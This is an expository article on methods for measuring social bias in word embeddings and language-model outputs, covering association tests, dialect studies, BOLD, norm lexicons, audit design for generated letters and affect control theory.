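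Osgood's raters reported how they felt about a concept, whereas GloVe vectors reflect which words occur near one another. If *sickness* is on the unpleasant list, *nurse* may score as unpleasant because people write about nurses and sickness together, even if patients feel quite differently about nurses.

### Prompting the model to sort the words

Companies often keep their chatbots' internal vectors private, and the further training that turns a model into a polite assistant can change what it writes. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore built a test that needs only the model's answers. The prompt in this LLM Word Association Test instructs the model to go through a shuffled list of words and write one of two names or group labels, such as Julia or Ben, after each word. Half the words fit a stereotype of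 one group, and the rest fit a stereotype of the other.

The score is the share of stereotypically female words assigned to Julia plus the share of stereotypically male words assigned to Ben, minus 1. If Julia gets 8 of 10 home words and Ben gets 7 of 10 office words, the score is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. A score of 1 means every word was assigned according to the stereotype, 0 means there was no overall pattern, and −1 means every word was assigned against the stereotype.

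This calculation follows Bai and colleagues' worked example. Their printed formula differs slightly because it divides by the number of words each name received. Julia has 11 words (8 home and 3 office) and Ben has 9, so the score is 8/11 + 7/9 − 1, or about 0.505. The gap between the two methods is sometimes larger, as in their own example, which scores 0.29 by one and 0.35 by the other. The printed formula is also undefined if the model gives every word to one name. Comparing scores between studies therefore requires knowing which version each used.

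Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, using more than 33,000 prompts. They found significant bias on 19 of the 21, all except those involving Asian and Hispanic names. On sexual orientation, the models tended to pair gay people with positive words, the reverse of the stereotype. Larger models tended to show more bias than smaller ones. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black", a score of 1. In another, it assigned five of seven humanities subjects to girls and five of seven sciences to boys, a score of 0.43.

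The same GPT-4 had looked nearly unbiased on more direct tests. When a question didn't give enough information to answer it, such as which of two people had not worked hard enough, the model correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. Its passages about different social groups were also similar in sentiment and emotion, but a sentiment score can miss a difference in potency.

One of the 21 stereotypes concerned power. Models had to divide words for power, such as *leader* and *command*, and "powerless" words, such as *supporter* and *advocate*, between male and female names. They tended to give women the powerless words. This is about as close as the test comes to measuring potency, Osgood's second dimension. But an advocate may be formidable, and *supporter* and *advocate* are both fairly warm words, so the list probably mixes potency with evaluation.

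The format requires a model to assign each word to someone, so the model cannot answer "neither". A slight preference that always goes the same way scores as high as a strong one. A score of 1 therefore means that the model applied the stereotype consistently, but the score doesn't measure how negatively the model portrays anyone.

### From associations to decisions

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the associations were accompanied by unequal treatment. In one task, GPT-4 first wrote profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and then recommended which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. It tended to recommend Julia for the wedding workshop. Across all the models, the decisions showed significant bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though the bias was weaker than in the word test. The bias mostly disadvantaged the marginalised group,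 but decisions about sexual orientation favoured gay candidates.

In a separate analysis, GPT-4 did both tasks within one prompt. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. The paper uses the word "chance", but the figure comes from a logistic regression, which gives odds. If the probability of a discriminatory decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 73% at a score of 1.

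That link probably overstates how well the test would predict ordinary behaviour. The prompt for the decision included GPT-4's own word assignments, and the decisions closely mirrored the word lists, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. The results also depended on forcing a comparison. The gap was much smaller when the prompt described only one person and called for a yes or no. GPT-4 then approved of a female student studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time.

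*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach on ten models, including GPT-5 Mini. It tested six traits that research on German attitudes links with dialect speakers: careless, closed-minded, friendly, rural, temperamental and uneducated. Each prompt described a writer of standard German and a writer of one of seven dialects, such as Bavarian or Low German. In half of the experiment the prompt named the dialect, and in the other half it showed a passage from a dialect Wikipedia article beside a standard German translation. The model then divided ten adjectives between the two writers. Five of the adjectives described the trait and five described its opposite.

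Testing ten models on six traits, with two ways of presenting the dialect, gave 120 results, and all but 7 showed significant bias. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.98 for *uneducated* when the prompt named the dialect and 1.0 when it showed dialect text. Bui and colleagues also scrambled about half the words in the standard German passages. For every trait except friendliness, the models showed more bias against real dialect than against the scrambled text, so unusual spelling alone does not explain the bias.

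In the decision task, which came closer to practical harm, the models wrote profiles of the two writers and then recommended, for example, which should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. When the prompt named the dialect, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scored 0.93 on these job decisions on the same scale from −1 to 1, which means it made the stereotypical choice about 96 or 97 times in 100. Naming the dialect usually produced more bias than showing text written in it, which suggests that the training meant to suppress open prejudice has not covered dialects very well.

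The oddest results were for friendliness. Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendly. In the association task, 14 of the 20 friendliness results were significant, and in 9 of those the models assigned the unfriendly words to the dialect writer. In the decision task, however, the models' decisions matched the human stereotype. An auditor who had only the association scores would have got the direction of this bias wrong.

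The study's six pairs of opposites already resemble a semantic differential. The pairs containing careless, closed-minded, unfriendly and uneducated each have an obviously bad end, so they largely measure evaluation. Temperamental–calm is the closest to an activity scale. Rural–urban is partly a matter of fact, since dialects are more common outside cities. None of the six clearly measures potency.

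### Which group is responsible for the score?

In the flower and insect example, the effect size does not show which way each word leans or how large the differences are. Adding 0.30 to each of the four scores leaves d at 1.79, although *wasp* and *moth* now both lean toward pleasant. Dividing the original scores by ten also leaves d at 1.79, although the differences are then only a tenth as large.

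Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, designed a multilevel test to expose these cases. It reports the usual effect size first, then a separate effect size for each target group, comparing that group's similarity to the two attribute lists without reference to the other group. Finally, it lists the four average cosines that underlie these effect sizes. Wolfe and colleagues reran the 2017 tests on the same vectors, and some of the results look quite different when broken down this way. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

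| Groups compared | Attributes | Usual effect size | First group alone | Second group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments, weapons | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.53* | 1.15* | −0.59* |
| Young people's names, old people's names | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.21* | 1.09* | 0.94* |
| Male names, female names | career, family | 1.81* | 0.31 | −1.39* |
| Mathematics, arts | male, female | 1.05* | 0.38 | −0.33 |

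In the word vectors, weapons are associated more with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones. Old people's names are associated more with pleasant words, but less strongly than young people's names are. The career and family result comes mainly from the link between women's names and family words. Men's names are not significantly closer to either career or family words.

The mathematics and arts result rests on tiny differences. Mathematics words have an average cosine of 0.10 with male words and 0.09 with female words. For arts words, the figures are 0.23 and 0.24. Wolfe and colleagues consider this sensitivity a strength of the original test, provided researchers also report the lower levels. That seems right, because a small, consistent difference is worth finding, but a reader who sees only "1.05" will imagine a large one.

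Psychologists have had a similar argument about the human test. Critics claimed in 2015 that a score of zero on the race IAT does not mean an absence of preference, and that the test overestimates by about 30% the share of people who prefer white people to black people. Greenwald and colleagues responded with an analysis of 36 studies and 9,808 respondents, whose results almost exactly fit the view that zero means no preference. That defence depends on a theory of how people's attitudes and identities fit together, so it doesn't apply to word vectors.

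The prompt-based test has no direct equivalent of ML-EAT. A model that assigns an unpleasant word to one group can't also assign it to the other, so a tester can't tell from the answers whether the model is biased against the first group or in favour of the second. To separate the two, the tester would have to change the prompt to allow "both" and "neither", or present one group at a time.

### Word lists, rare names and different vectors

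A WEAT score also depends on choices unrelated to the groups being compared, such as the method used to produce the word vectors. In *Are We Consistently Biased?*, Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) ran the same tests on vectors that several methods had produced from the same English Wikipedia text. The GloVe vectors showed bias on every test, while the fastText and CBOW vectors showed significant bias on only some. Caliskan and colleagues had reported that all their findings held up with a second set of vectors, trained on news articles. Both results can be true, but they mean that testing one set of vectors is not enough.

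Small changes to the word lists can also substantially change the scores, as several studies cited in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2024) found for earlier bias measures. Bommasani and Liang propose a measure that, like WEAT, is based on average vectors, and report that it stays stable when they vary the lists. Its scores also tracked the shares of women and men in 104 occupations, while those of some other measures were unrelated or inversely related to the employment figures. So many published scores are sensitive to word lists, but this fault can probably be avoided.

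Rare words can make the effect size misleading. In the vectors that Wolfe and colleagues examined, African American names had average cosines between −0.01 and 0.02 with every attribute list, pleasant or unpleasant, probably because these names appear too seldom in the training text to have formed strong associations. The usual effect size was still large, from 1.28 to 1.49, because European American names were closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. Under-representation is a form of bias, but it calls for a different remedy from hostility. The human test can go wrong in a similar way, because people sort unfamiliar categories slowly, which can make those categories look disliked.

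### Do vector scores predict behaviour?

Even a stable score is of limited use if it is unrelated to how a system treats people. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested this for WEAT in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020). They made vectors with different amounts of bias by removing it from some and exaggerating it in others, then measured whether systems built on the vectors worked equally well for different groups. WEAT scores usually did not correlate with the differences in performance between groups.

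One possible explanation is that the two tests measured different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the analysis with matched words. If the application test involves stereotypically male and female jobs, for instance, the vector test uses those jobs too. It finds that researchers can trust the vector scores in some settings but not in others.

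Schröder and colleagues argue that there is a substantial link between word associations and classifier bias, at least when the associations are measured with a better score. Their SAME score divides by the length of g, which makes results comparable between models, and averages the sizes of the word scores, ignoring their signs. They built 66 classifiers on 22 language models to guess people's occupations from short biographies without names or pronouns. Some of the classifiers used vectors with part of the gender information removed. For most models, the classifier tended to recognise women more reliably than men in occupations whose biographies lay closer to female words.

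Comparisons between whole models were much weaker. Schröder and colleagues mostly found no significant correlation between a model's overall score and its overall bias in use. When they took pairs of models that differed clearly in gender bias on the biographies, SAME correctly identified the more biased one 66% of the time and WEAT 51%, about chance. In a test that compared the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, WEAT was right about gender for every pair, while SAME was right less than 20% of the time, possibly because it ignores signs and so cannot distinguish a stereotype from its reverse. These results support using vector scores to find where in a model a bias lies, but the scores are a weak basis for certifying that one model is fairer than another.

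Prompt-based scores predict a model's decisions somewhat better than embedding-based scores do. Bai and colleagues compared GPT-4's word assignments with scores from OpenAI's separately published embedding models, since GPT-4's own vectors were unavailable. The two sets of scores correlated at .36 across individual prompts and .72 when averaged by stereotype, and the word assignments predicted GPT-4's decisions better. Using embeddings from different models put the embedding-based scores at a slight disadvantage.

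Bommasani and Liang measured gender bias in the training text of GPT-2, a small and now very old OpenAI model, in its internal vectors and in 250,000 passages it had generated. The vectors were more biased than the training text, but the generated passages were slightly less biased. This finding matters most for an audit of writing, because the vectors gave the wrong impression of the model's actual output, and only measuring the passages could correct it. Bommasani and Liang warn that the hidden bias could still surface when someone trains the model further for a particular job.

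## How can generated text be scored on the three dimensions?

Osgood's raters judged single words, but readers can use the same scales to rate how a model's text portrays a person. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model writes equally strong recommendation letters for people from two groups, A and B. The auditor generates letters from prompts that differ only in the group, hides the group from readers, has them rate the people described, and compares the two groups' average evaluation, potency and activity scores. Researchers have tried most of these steps, but usually separately.

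### Writing the prompts

The prompts come in matched pairs. One prompt might request a letter for Emily, who has managed a warehouse for six years, and the other would differ only in the name. A quirk of wording could produce a gap in scores within any single pair, so the auditor needs many pairs covering different jobs and occasions.

The prompt can name the group outright or imply it with a first name. Naming it can distort the result. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) inserted racial adjectives into ready-made sentences and had a dozen models label each sentence positive, neutral or negative. The models tended to mislabel positive and neutral sentences as negative more often when the sentences mentioned white people than when they mentioned other groups. Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect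 that this reflects the rarity of phrases like "White president" and has little to do with attitudes. American writers usually mention race only when a person is not white, so such phrases tend to appear in unusual contexts.

First names avoid this problem, but they also suggest age and social class, so the auditor should use several for each group. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) write questions that state the group, which gives a clear baseline, and can then convert them to use names such as Bob and Alice instead.

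The tone of the prompt also matters. Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, found that when a prompt put two characters in a story, the characters nearly always cooperated and supported each other. They added prompts that called for conflict or disappointment. An audit of letters could likewise include critical performance reviews, because differences in evaluation are hard to detect when every text is glowing.

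A model writes a different text each time it receives the same prompt, so the auditor samples many texts per prompt. Staab and colleagues found that some of their questions seemed to reveal bias only because the answers varied at random. They therefore sampled three answers for each group. Three may be enough to screen questions, but it is too few to measure the size of a gap.

### Rating the person in the text

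Before anyone rates the letters, the auditor replaces the name with a placeholder and removes other clues to the group. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) used "XYZ" as the placeholder in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, but their published examples still contain "his" and "her". In *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) replaced people's names with "Person" but warned that other words might still hint at the group. The auditor can check for remaining clues by asking a few readers to guess the group and seeing whether they do better than chance.

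Some clues to a person's identity are also part of how the text portrays them. If a letter calls someone "a rare woman in this field", deleting the phrase also deletes evidence of that portrayal. The auditor should set such letters aside and analyse them separately.

The instructions should ask readers to rate the person described, because a text can be gloomy and still present its subject favorably. One of Sheng and colleagues' examples describes someone known for kindness who died alone. The sentence is sad, but it makes the reader think well of the person.

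Readers then rate the person on three or four scales per dimension. Suitable scales are good–bad, nice–awful and helpful–unhelpful for evaluation; powerful–powerless, strong–weak and dominant–submissive for potency; and active–passive, lively–lifeless and fast–slow for activity. The auditor should exclude young–old and masculine–feminine because they describe the groups themselves. The software switches the left and right ends of each scale at random, so that a reader's preference for one side of the page does not bias every score in the same direction. The auditor recodes the marks from −3 to +3, checks that the scales within each dimension correlate for these texts, and averages them into three scores.

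### The swap check

If readers can see the group, their ratings mix the connotation of the text with their own attitude to the group. In the simplest case the two add up:

rating = c(text) + r(group)

where c is what the text conveys and r is what the reader adds on seeing the group. The raw gap between the two sets of letters is then

raw gap = [c(B letters) − c(A letters)] + [r(B) − r(A)]

The auditor wants to measure the first bracket, so the second has to be removed by hiding the group from readers. If the group can't be hidden, or the auditor doubts that hiding it worked, a swap check can measure the second bracket directly. Some readers see a letter with a name associated with group A, and others see the same letter with a name associated with group B. The wording is identical, so any systematic difference in ratings comes from the readers.

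Here is an example with invented numbers. Readers who can see the names rate the people in B's letters +0.1 on evaluation, −1.2 on potency and −0.4 on activity relative to those in A's letters. In the swap check, they mark identical text 0.3 lower on potency when it carries a B name, with no difference on the other two dimensions. The average potency ratings might look like this:

| | Read under an A name | Read under a B name |
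|---|---|---|
| Letters written for A | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Letters written for B | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The raw gap compares 1.5 with 0.3. Within a row only the name changes, and potency drops by 0.3. Within a column only the letters change, and potency drops by 0.9. The corrected differences are therefore +0.1, −0.9 and −0.4, and the distance between the groups is

D = √(0.1² + 0.9² + 0.4²) = √0.98 ≈ 0.99

D would have been 1.27 without the correction. Potency accounts for 83% of the corrected squared distance. The letters present B's people as equally good but clearly weaker and somewhat less active.

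The subtraction works here because the name has the same effect on both sets of letters. If a B name lowered the ratings of B's letters by 0.6 and left A's letters unchanged, no single correction would be right, and the auditor should report the two columns separately. The correction also adds uncertainty. If the standard errors are 0.20 for the raw gap and 0.15 for a separate swap check, the corrected gap has a standard error of 0.25.

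Employers see the applicants' names on the letters, so applicants face the full gap of 1.2. The model's wording accounts for 0.9 of that gap, but the remaining 0.3 still matters to applicants.

### Comparing the groups

Letters from the same prompt resemble one another, and a harsh reader lowers the score of every letter they read. An analysis that treats all the ratings as independent will therefore make the gap look more certain than it is. A mixed-effects model, a form of regression, deals with this. For each dimension, the auditor fits

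y = μ + (β + bₚ)·g + uₚ + vᵣ + wₜ + e

where y is one reader's score for one letter, g is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, and β is the average gap. The term uₚ allows for prompts that produce higher or lower scores in both groups, and bₚ for prompts with a larger or smaller gap. The terms vᵣ and wₜ do the same for individual readers and letters, and e is leftover noise. Treating prompts and readers as random effects means treating them as samples from the many prompts and readers that the auditor could have used, so the error bars on β cover those as well.

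Invented numbers show what this does to the design. Suppose the gap varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, and letters from the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 1. With 10 prompt pairs and 20 letters per group from each, and ignoring noise from readers, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.5²/10 + 2 × 1²/200) ≈ 0.19

Treating all 400 letters as independent would give 0.10. Doubling the letters per prompt reduces the true figure only to 0.17, while doubling the number of prompts reduces it to 0.13. If the auditor can add more letters, they should come from new prompts.

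The average score can also hide a few scathing letters among many favorable ones. Plotting the scores is an easy first step towards spotting them. *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, a 2025 survey of bias measures, includes methods that compare the whole distribution of texts between groups.

### Readers, word lists or another model?

Rating by people is slow, so most studies of generated text have used a norm lexicon or a model instead.

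| Scorer | What the score captures | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | The impression that the whole text gives of the person | High | Attitudes to the group, if clues remain, and disagreement over potency |
| Norm lexicon | The average connotation of the words | Close to nothing | Ignores negation and word sense, and scores the group words |
| Judge model | The portrayal of the person, if the instructions are precise | Low | Biases of its own, and confusion between discussing bias and showing it |

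**Human readers** understand negation, irony and faint praise, and the method is meant to measure their reactions. But if five people rate each of 400 letters on 12 scales, they make 24,000 judgments. At the 5 to 10 a minute that Darnell thought people could sustain, the ratings would take 40 to 80 hours in total, plus the time to read the letters.

Readers agree reasonably well about evaluation. Sheng and colleagues had three people label each text positive, neutral or negative, and the labels correlated at .76 for overall sentiment and .80 for attitude toward the person. Potency may be harder to agree on. *Sentence level estimation of psycholinguistic norms using joint multidimensional annotations* (2020) collected ratings of valence, arousal and dominance for whole sentences and used them to predict expert ratings. The predictions for dominance were poor, possibly because the raters disagreed.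 An auditor who expects a potency gap should therefore plan for more readers than they would need to test evaluation.

**A norm lexicon** replaces these readers' judgments with existing human ratings of single words. The simplest text score is the average rating of the words that appear in the lexicon, though there are more elaborate scoring rules. The best-known lexicon comes from Saif Mohammad at Canada's National Research Council. *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (Mohammad, 2018) describes the first version, which has about 20,000 English words and is the one Dodds and colleagues later analysed. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) describes an expanded version with 44,928 words and 10,073 phrases.

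For the new entries, about eight people rated each term on each dimension, from −3 to 3, and Mohammad rescaled the averages to run from −1 to 1. When he split the raters at random into two halves, the two sets of scores correlated at .99 for valence, .98 for arousal and .96 for dominance. The instructions probably increased this agreement by telling raters to choose the answer that most English speakers would agree with. In *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons*, Mohammad (2020) reports that this kind of question produces more agreement than one about the rater's own feelings. The scores therefore describe what the raters believed to be the common view, and about 95% of the raters lived in the United States.

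The dominance question is about what the word is associated with, so it is closer to potency than ratings of how much in control the rater feels. The instructions also separate dominance from sentiment, giving a tyrant as an example of something bad and strong. But they keep the mixed descriptions that Dodds and colleagues criticised, so dominance may still overlap with evaluation. If it does, a distance D calculated from lexicon scores counts part of an evaluation gap twice.

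In the new ratings, 0 means that a word has no association either way. The 2018 scores came from comparisons between words, and Mohammad warns that the midpoint of such a scale does not separate positive words from negative ones. An auditor using the 2018 scores can compare two groups' averages but should not read much into whether either one is above the midpoint.

The errors in individual texts can be large. "She was never weak or passive" praises a strong person but contains two words for weakness. *Patient* gets the same score whether a letter describes a calm colleague or mentions people in hospital. *Towards a science of human stories* (2017), which traced the emotional course of books in windows of 10,000 words, cautions that word-list methods usually do worse than random on single sentences. Averages over many texts are much more accurate. *Emotion Granularity from Text* (2024) reports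 earlier work showing that lexicon scores could track human-labelled changes in emotion with an accuracy of at least 0.9 when each average covered 100 or more texts.

Scoring more text does not remove errors that differ between the groups. The most obvious source of such errors is the group words themselves, which may be in the lexicon. Suppose a letter has 20 ordinary words with an average dominance of 0.30 and mentions the person's group five times. If the lexicon gives A's group word 0.30 and B's −0.20 (invented scores), the same letter averages 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B. Mohammad notes that some terms for demographic groups have low valence scores and advises users to remove unsuitable entries. Scoring each letter twice, the second time with the group words exchanged, takes seconds and shows whether those words change the score.

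**A judge model** is a language model that rates the text in place of a reader. It can account for negation and answer questions about a particular person, and it costs far less than a panel of readers. Staab and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, giving it the answers for all the groups together for each question. It rated how biased the answers were, whether the difference between them was relevant to the question, whether they openly discussed the bias, and whether the model being tested had refused to answer for one group. The extra ratings were necessary because judge models tended to rate answers that discussed a bias as if they showed it.

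This design detects unequal answers, but a single bias score does not give the direction of the difference. One prompt asked for an email proposing how three company founders should divide their shares. Grok 4 proposed giving a male user 40% and the final say over major decisions, but proposed equal shares and collaboration with the other founders when the user was female. Potency ratings would show that the first email presents a more powerful person. The auditor would get these ratings by giving the judge one text at a time, with the user's group hidden, and the same scales that people use.

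Hiding the group matters as much with a judge model as with a human rater. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), models rated two language varieties, one of them Straattaal, an urban variety of Dutch. GPT-5.1's average ratings of the two differed by about 10 units on evaluation and 45 on social class. If a judge model recognised the variety, its scores for any text written in it could shift by a similar amount. Judge models have other faults, so an auditor should compare their scores with human ratings on a sample of texts before using the models to score the rest.

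### Regard and BOLD

Sheng and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to measure how generated text portrays the person or group it describes. They called the attitude toward that person or group *regard*, to distinguish it from sentiment, the text's overall tone. Each prompt named a man or woman, a Black or White person, or a gay or straight person, followed by a phrase such as "worked as" or "was known for", and the model completed the sentence. They had people label 360 of the resulting texts and used the 302 that received a clear label to build an automatic classifier, which was right a little under 80% of the time.

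Sentiment was a good substitute for regard in texts about how people were thought of, where human labels for the two correlated at .95, but a weaker one in texts about jobs, where they correlated at .70. Two automatic sentiment tools rated a sentence about someone who had worked as a pimp as neutral, because none of its words is emotional. GPT-2's sentences about jobs showed lower regard for the Black, female and gay subjects than for their counterparts, while its sentences about reputation showed lower regard for men than for women. Regard is a form of evaluation, so neither result measures potency or activity.

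Dhamala and colleagues extended the approach to all three dimensions in 2021. BOLD contains 23,679 prompts about 43 groups, which are defined by profession, gender, race, religion or political ideology. Each prompt is the first six to nine words of a sentence from Wikipedia. The researchers scored the models' continuations for sentiment, toxicity, and valence, arousal and dominance, and measured regard for some of the groups. They used a neural network to predict ratings for words missing from their norm lexicon, then combined the word scores with the formula

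text score = Σ sgn(wᵢ)wᵢ² / Σ |wᵢ|

where wᵢ is the score of one word, from −1 to 1, and sgn(wᵢ) is its sign. This gives more weight to strongly coloured words. Three words scoring 0.8, 0.1 and −0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.27 but a BOLD score of 0.64. Most of the models in the study, which included GPT-2, showed larger differences between groups than Wikipedia's own sentences did.

BOLD's prompts sound natural but are not matched, so a sentence about an actor and one about an actress may differ in much more than gender. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) ran BOLD on 11 versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen models. On a good–bad measure, texts about atheism scored 0.72 to 1.02 lower than texts about Christianity. Some of that gap may be prejudice, but some may come from the prompts, because Wikipedia's sentences about atheism are more likely to mention rejection and disbelief.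 Actresses scored only 0.01 to 0.07 higher than actors. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found similarly small gender gaps in sentiment, with two models writing slightly more positively about women.

Researchers still use BOLD's three affective scores, but sometimes in a way that hides differences between groups. *MASCRDM* (2026), which describes a system for reducing risks in model training, treats scores closer to zero as less biased. By that standard, a model that writes warmly about every group looks worse than one that is mildly positive about one group and mildly negative about another.

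*PhDGPT* (2024) also scores text on all three dimensions. The researchers had GPT-3.5 play a male or female graduate student or professor, answer a questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress, and explain its answers. They scored the explanations with a lexicon of valence, arousal and dominance norms for 5,553 words.

### Does text reproduce rating-scale data?

In *How Does Stereotype Content Differ across Data Sources?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2024) tested whether scores from text match people's answers on rating scales. They took existing ratings of how American society views ten occupations, including nurses, farmers and politicians. The ratings covered sociability, morality, ability, assertiveness, status and conservative beliefs. They then looked for the same information in adjectives from the same raters, sentences by other people, tweets, and about 81 stereotypes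 per occupation generated by ChatGPT.

One method replaces each occupation with "these people" and turns every sentence into a vector. It then scores each sentence by its position between two poles, which are defined by sentences such as "These people are always friendly" and their opposites. WEAT does much the same with words.

On morality and status, the text from every source ranked the ten occupations much as the ratings did, with correlations above .5. On sociability, ChatGPT's sentences correlated with the ratings at .56, but the tweets correlated negatively. Many tweets described nurses as exhausted by the pandemic, and some praise for accountants was probably sarcastic. With only ten occupations, a rank correlation must reach about .65 to be clearly distinguishable from chance, so the moderate correlations are weak evidence.

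For assertiveness, the closest of the six to the active side of potency, even the raters' own adjectives correlated at only .53 with their scale ratings. Farmers ranked last for assertiveness on the scales but second in the adjectives. The raters had apparently taken *assertive* to mean pushy, but in their own words they called farmers strong and hard-working. An auditor using only that scale would have concluded that raters saw farmers as weak.

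The study also shows that a text can leave out a dimension. Fraser and colleagues counted how many texts had a clear score on each dimension and found that few concerned beliefs. In earlier work they cite, people rated both doctors and nurses as warm and competent, but thought of competence more readily for doctors and warmth more readily for nurses. An audit should therefore report both the average potency score and how often each group's letters mention strength.

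### The audits of 2026

The largest recent audit covers many names but does not score generated text. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) put the names of politicians, countries and companies into the same sentences and had 16 models classify each sentence, for example by sentiment, leadership or financial risk. They collected 1.9 billion results across 12 tasks, with about 1,000 sentences per task, three languages and four prompt formats.

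They gave desirable labels positive weights and undesirable ones negative weights, and weighted each label by the probability that the model assigned to it. If s is the resulting score for one name in one sentence, the standardised score is

δ = (s − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for all the names in that sentence. Averaged over the tasks, Sweden scored +0.62 and North Korea −1.26. Female politicians averaged 0.075 and male politicians −0.019. Larger models showed more bias than smaller ones, and models with instruction training showed less than those without it.

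Because the sentences differ only in the name, this is in effect a swap check on models as raters. It measures how the name alone changes a model's rating, an effect that an audit of writing has to remove. The scores also use a single scale from undesirable to desirable. Far-right politicians scored lower than the others when the task was to judge their intentions (−0.131 against 0.017) but slightly higher on leadership (0.017 against −0.003). This pattern would fit a portrayal of them as bad but strong, which an average over the tasks hides.

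Pan and colleagues studied open-ended text by having three small models write stories of up to ten sentences set in 87 places, such as a school. For each type of two-character prompt, each model wrote 8,700 stories about gender and 10,440 each about race and religion. Another model, Qwen3-32B, listed the main traits of each character. In a hand-checked sample of 50 stories, it found 99% of the traits the researchers identified, and 93% of the traits it listed were correct.

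To find traits that went with a particular group, they calculated

S = (n_A − n_min) / N_A

where n_A is the number of group A's trait lists that contain the trait, n_min is the lowest such count among the other groups, and N_A is the number of lists for group A. They kept traits with a positive score and a statistically significant difference between groups, then removed those that were true by definition, such as *female*. With four racial groups, a trait needs only to be more common in group A than in the group where it is rarest. This explains how *nostalgic* could be among the top results for both white and Asian characters. The test also covers a great many traits, so some will pass by chance.

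The method can find associations that nobody thought to test, but it produces a list of traits without scores. Readers could rate those traits afterwards, and the gender results suggest that this would be worthwhile. When the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, wrote about one character at a time, the trait most distinctive of women was *determined*, which suggests strength. When it wrote about a man and a woman together, the trait was *nervous*, which suggests weakness. An audit that used only one type of story could therefore get the direction of a potency gap wrong.

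The studies differ in how much of the semantic differential they cover:

| Study | What it scored | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues | Generated sentences | Regard and sentiment | No | No |
| Dhamala and colleagues | Continuations of Wikipedia sentences | Valence, sentiment and regard | Dominance | Arousal |
| *PhDGPT* | Explanations of questionnaire answers | Valence | Dominance | Arousal |
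| Fraser and colleagues | Human and generated text about occupations | Morality and sociability | Partly, through status and assertiveness | No |
| Elbouanani and colleagues | Classifications of identical sentences | Desirability of the label | Only indirectly, through leadership | No |
| Pan and colleagues | Traits of characters in generated stories | No score | No score | No score |

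## How do word ratings combine into the connotation of a sentence?

"The nurse shouted at the patient" and "the patient shouted at the nurse" contain the same words, so averaging ratings from a norm lexicon gives them the same score. Suppose people rate *nurse* at 2.5 on evaluation and *patient* at 1.0. A published rating for *shout at* is −1.08. Both sentences then average 0.81, which is mildly pleasant. Readers would find neither sentence pleasant, and they would think worse of whoever did the shouting.

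Affect control theory, which Heise introduced in the 1970s, has a way to calculate that difference. It is a sociological theory about why people act as they do, but an auditor can use its arithmetic without accepting the rest of the theory.

### Affect control theory

The theory reduces an event to an actor, a behaviour and an object (the person acted on). Each has an EPA profile, the average rating that people give the word on its own. Reading about the event changes how good, strong and active each one seems, and these changed ratings are the impression.

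Researchers estimate the change from two rounds of ratings. People rate *employee*, *greet* and *employer* separately, and then rate all three again after reading "the employee greets the employer". A regression over many such events predicts the second set of ratings from the first. There are nine equations, one for each dimension of the actor, the behaviour and the object, and they share a general form:

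impression = constant + weighted ratings + weighted products of two or three ratings

The equations include products of ratings because the effect of a behaviour depends on who does it to whom. In *Affect Control Theory*, Robinson, Smith-Lovin and Wisecup explain the main terms in the equation for how good the actor seems. The largest weights, .468 and .425, belong to the actor's own evaluation and the behaviour's. The object's evaluation has a small positive weight, so the actor seems slightly better when the object is good. The most important product multiplies the behaviour's evaluation by the object's. It raises the actor's evaluation for kindness to good people or harshness to bad ones, and lowers it for the reverse.

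These evaluation effects seem fairly general. *Impressions from events* (Smith-Lovin, 2016), a reissue of research from the 1980s, compared a large study of events with four others, including one of Belfast school students and one of educated Egyptians and Lebanese. The evaluation results were very similar in all five.

### Who shouted at whom?

Mostafavi and Porter (2021), in *How emoji and word embedding helps to unveil emotional transitions*, print one of the nine equations in full and apply it to the nurse. Writing A, B and O for actor, behaviour and object, and e, p and a for the three dimensions, it is

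A′ₑ = −0.26 + 0.41Aₑ + 0.42Bₑ + 0.03Oₑ + 0.06Oₚ − 0.02Bₚ − 0.10Bₐ + 0.05AₑBₑ + 0.03AₑOₚ − 0.05BₑOₚ − 0.05BₚOₑ + 0.12BₑOₑ + 0.03AₑBₑOₑ − 0.02AₑBₑOₚ

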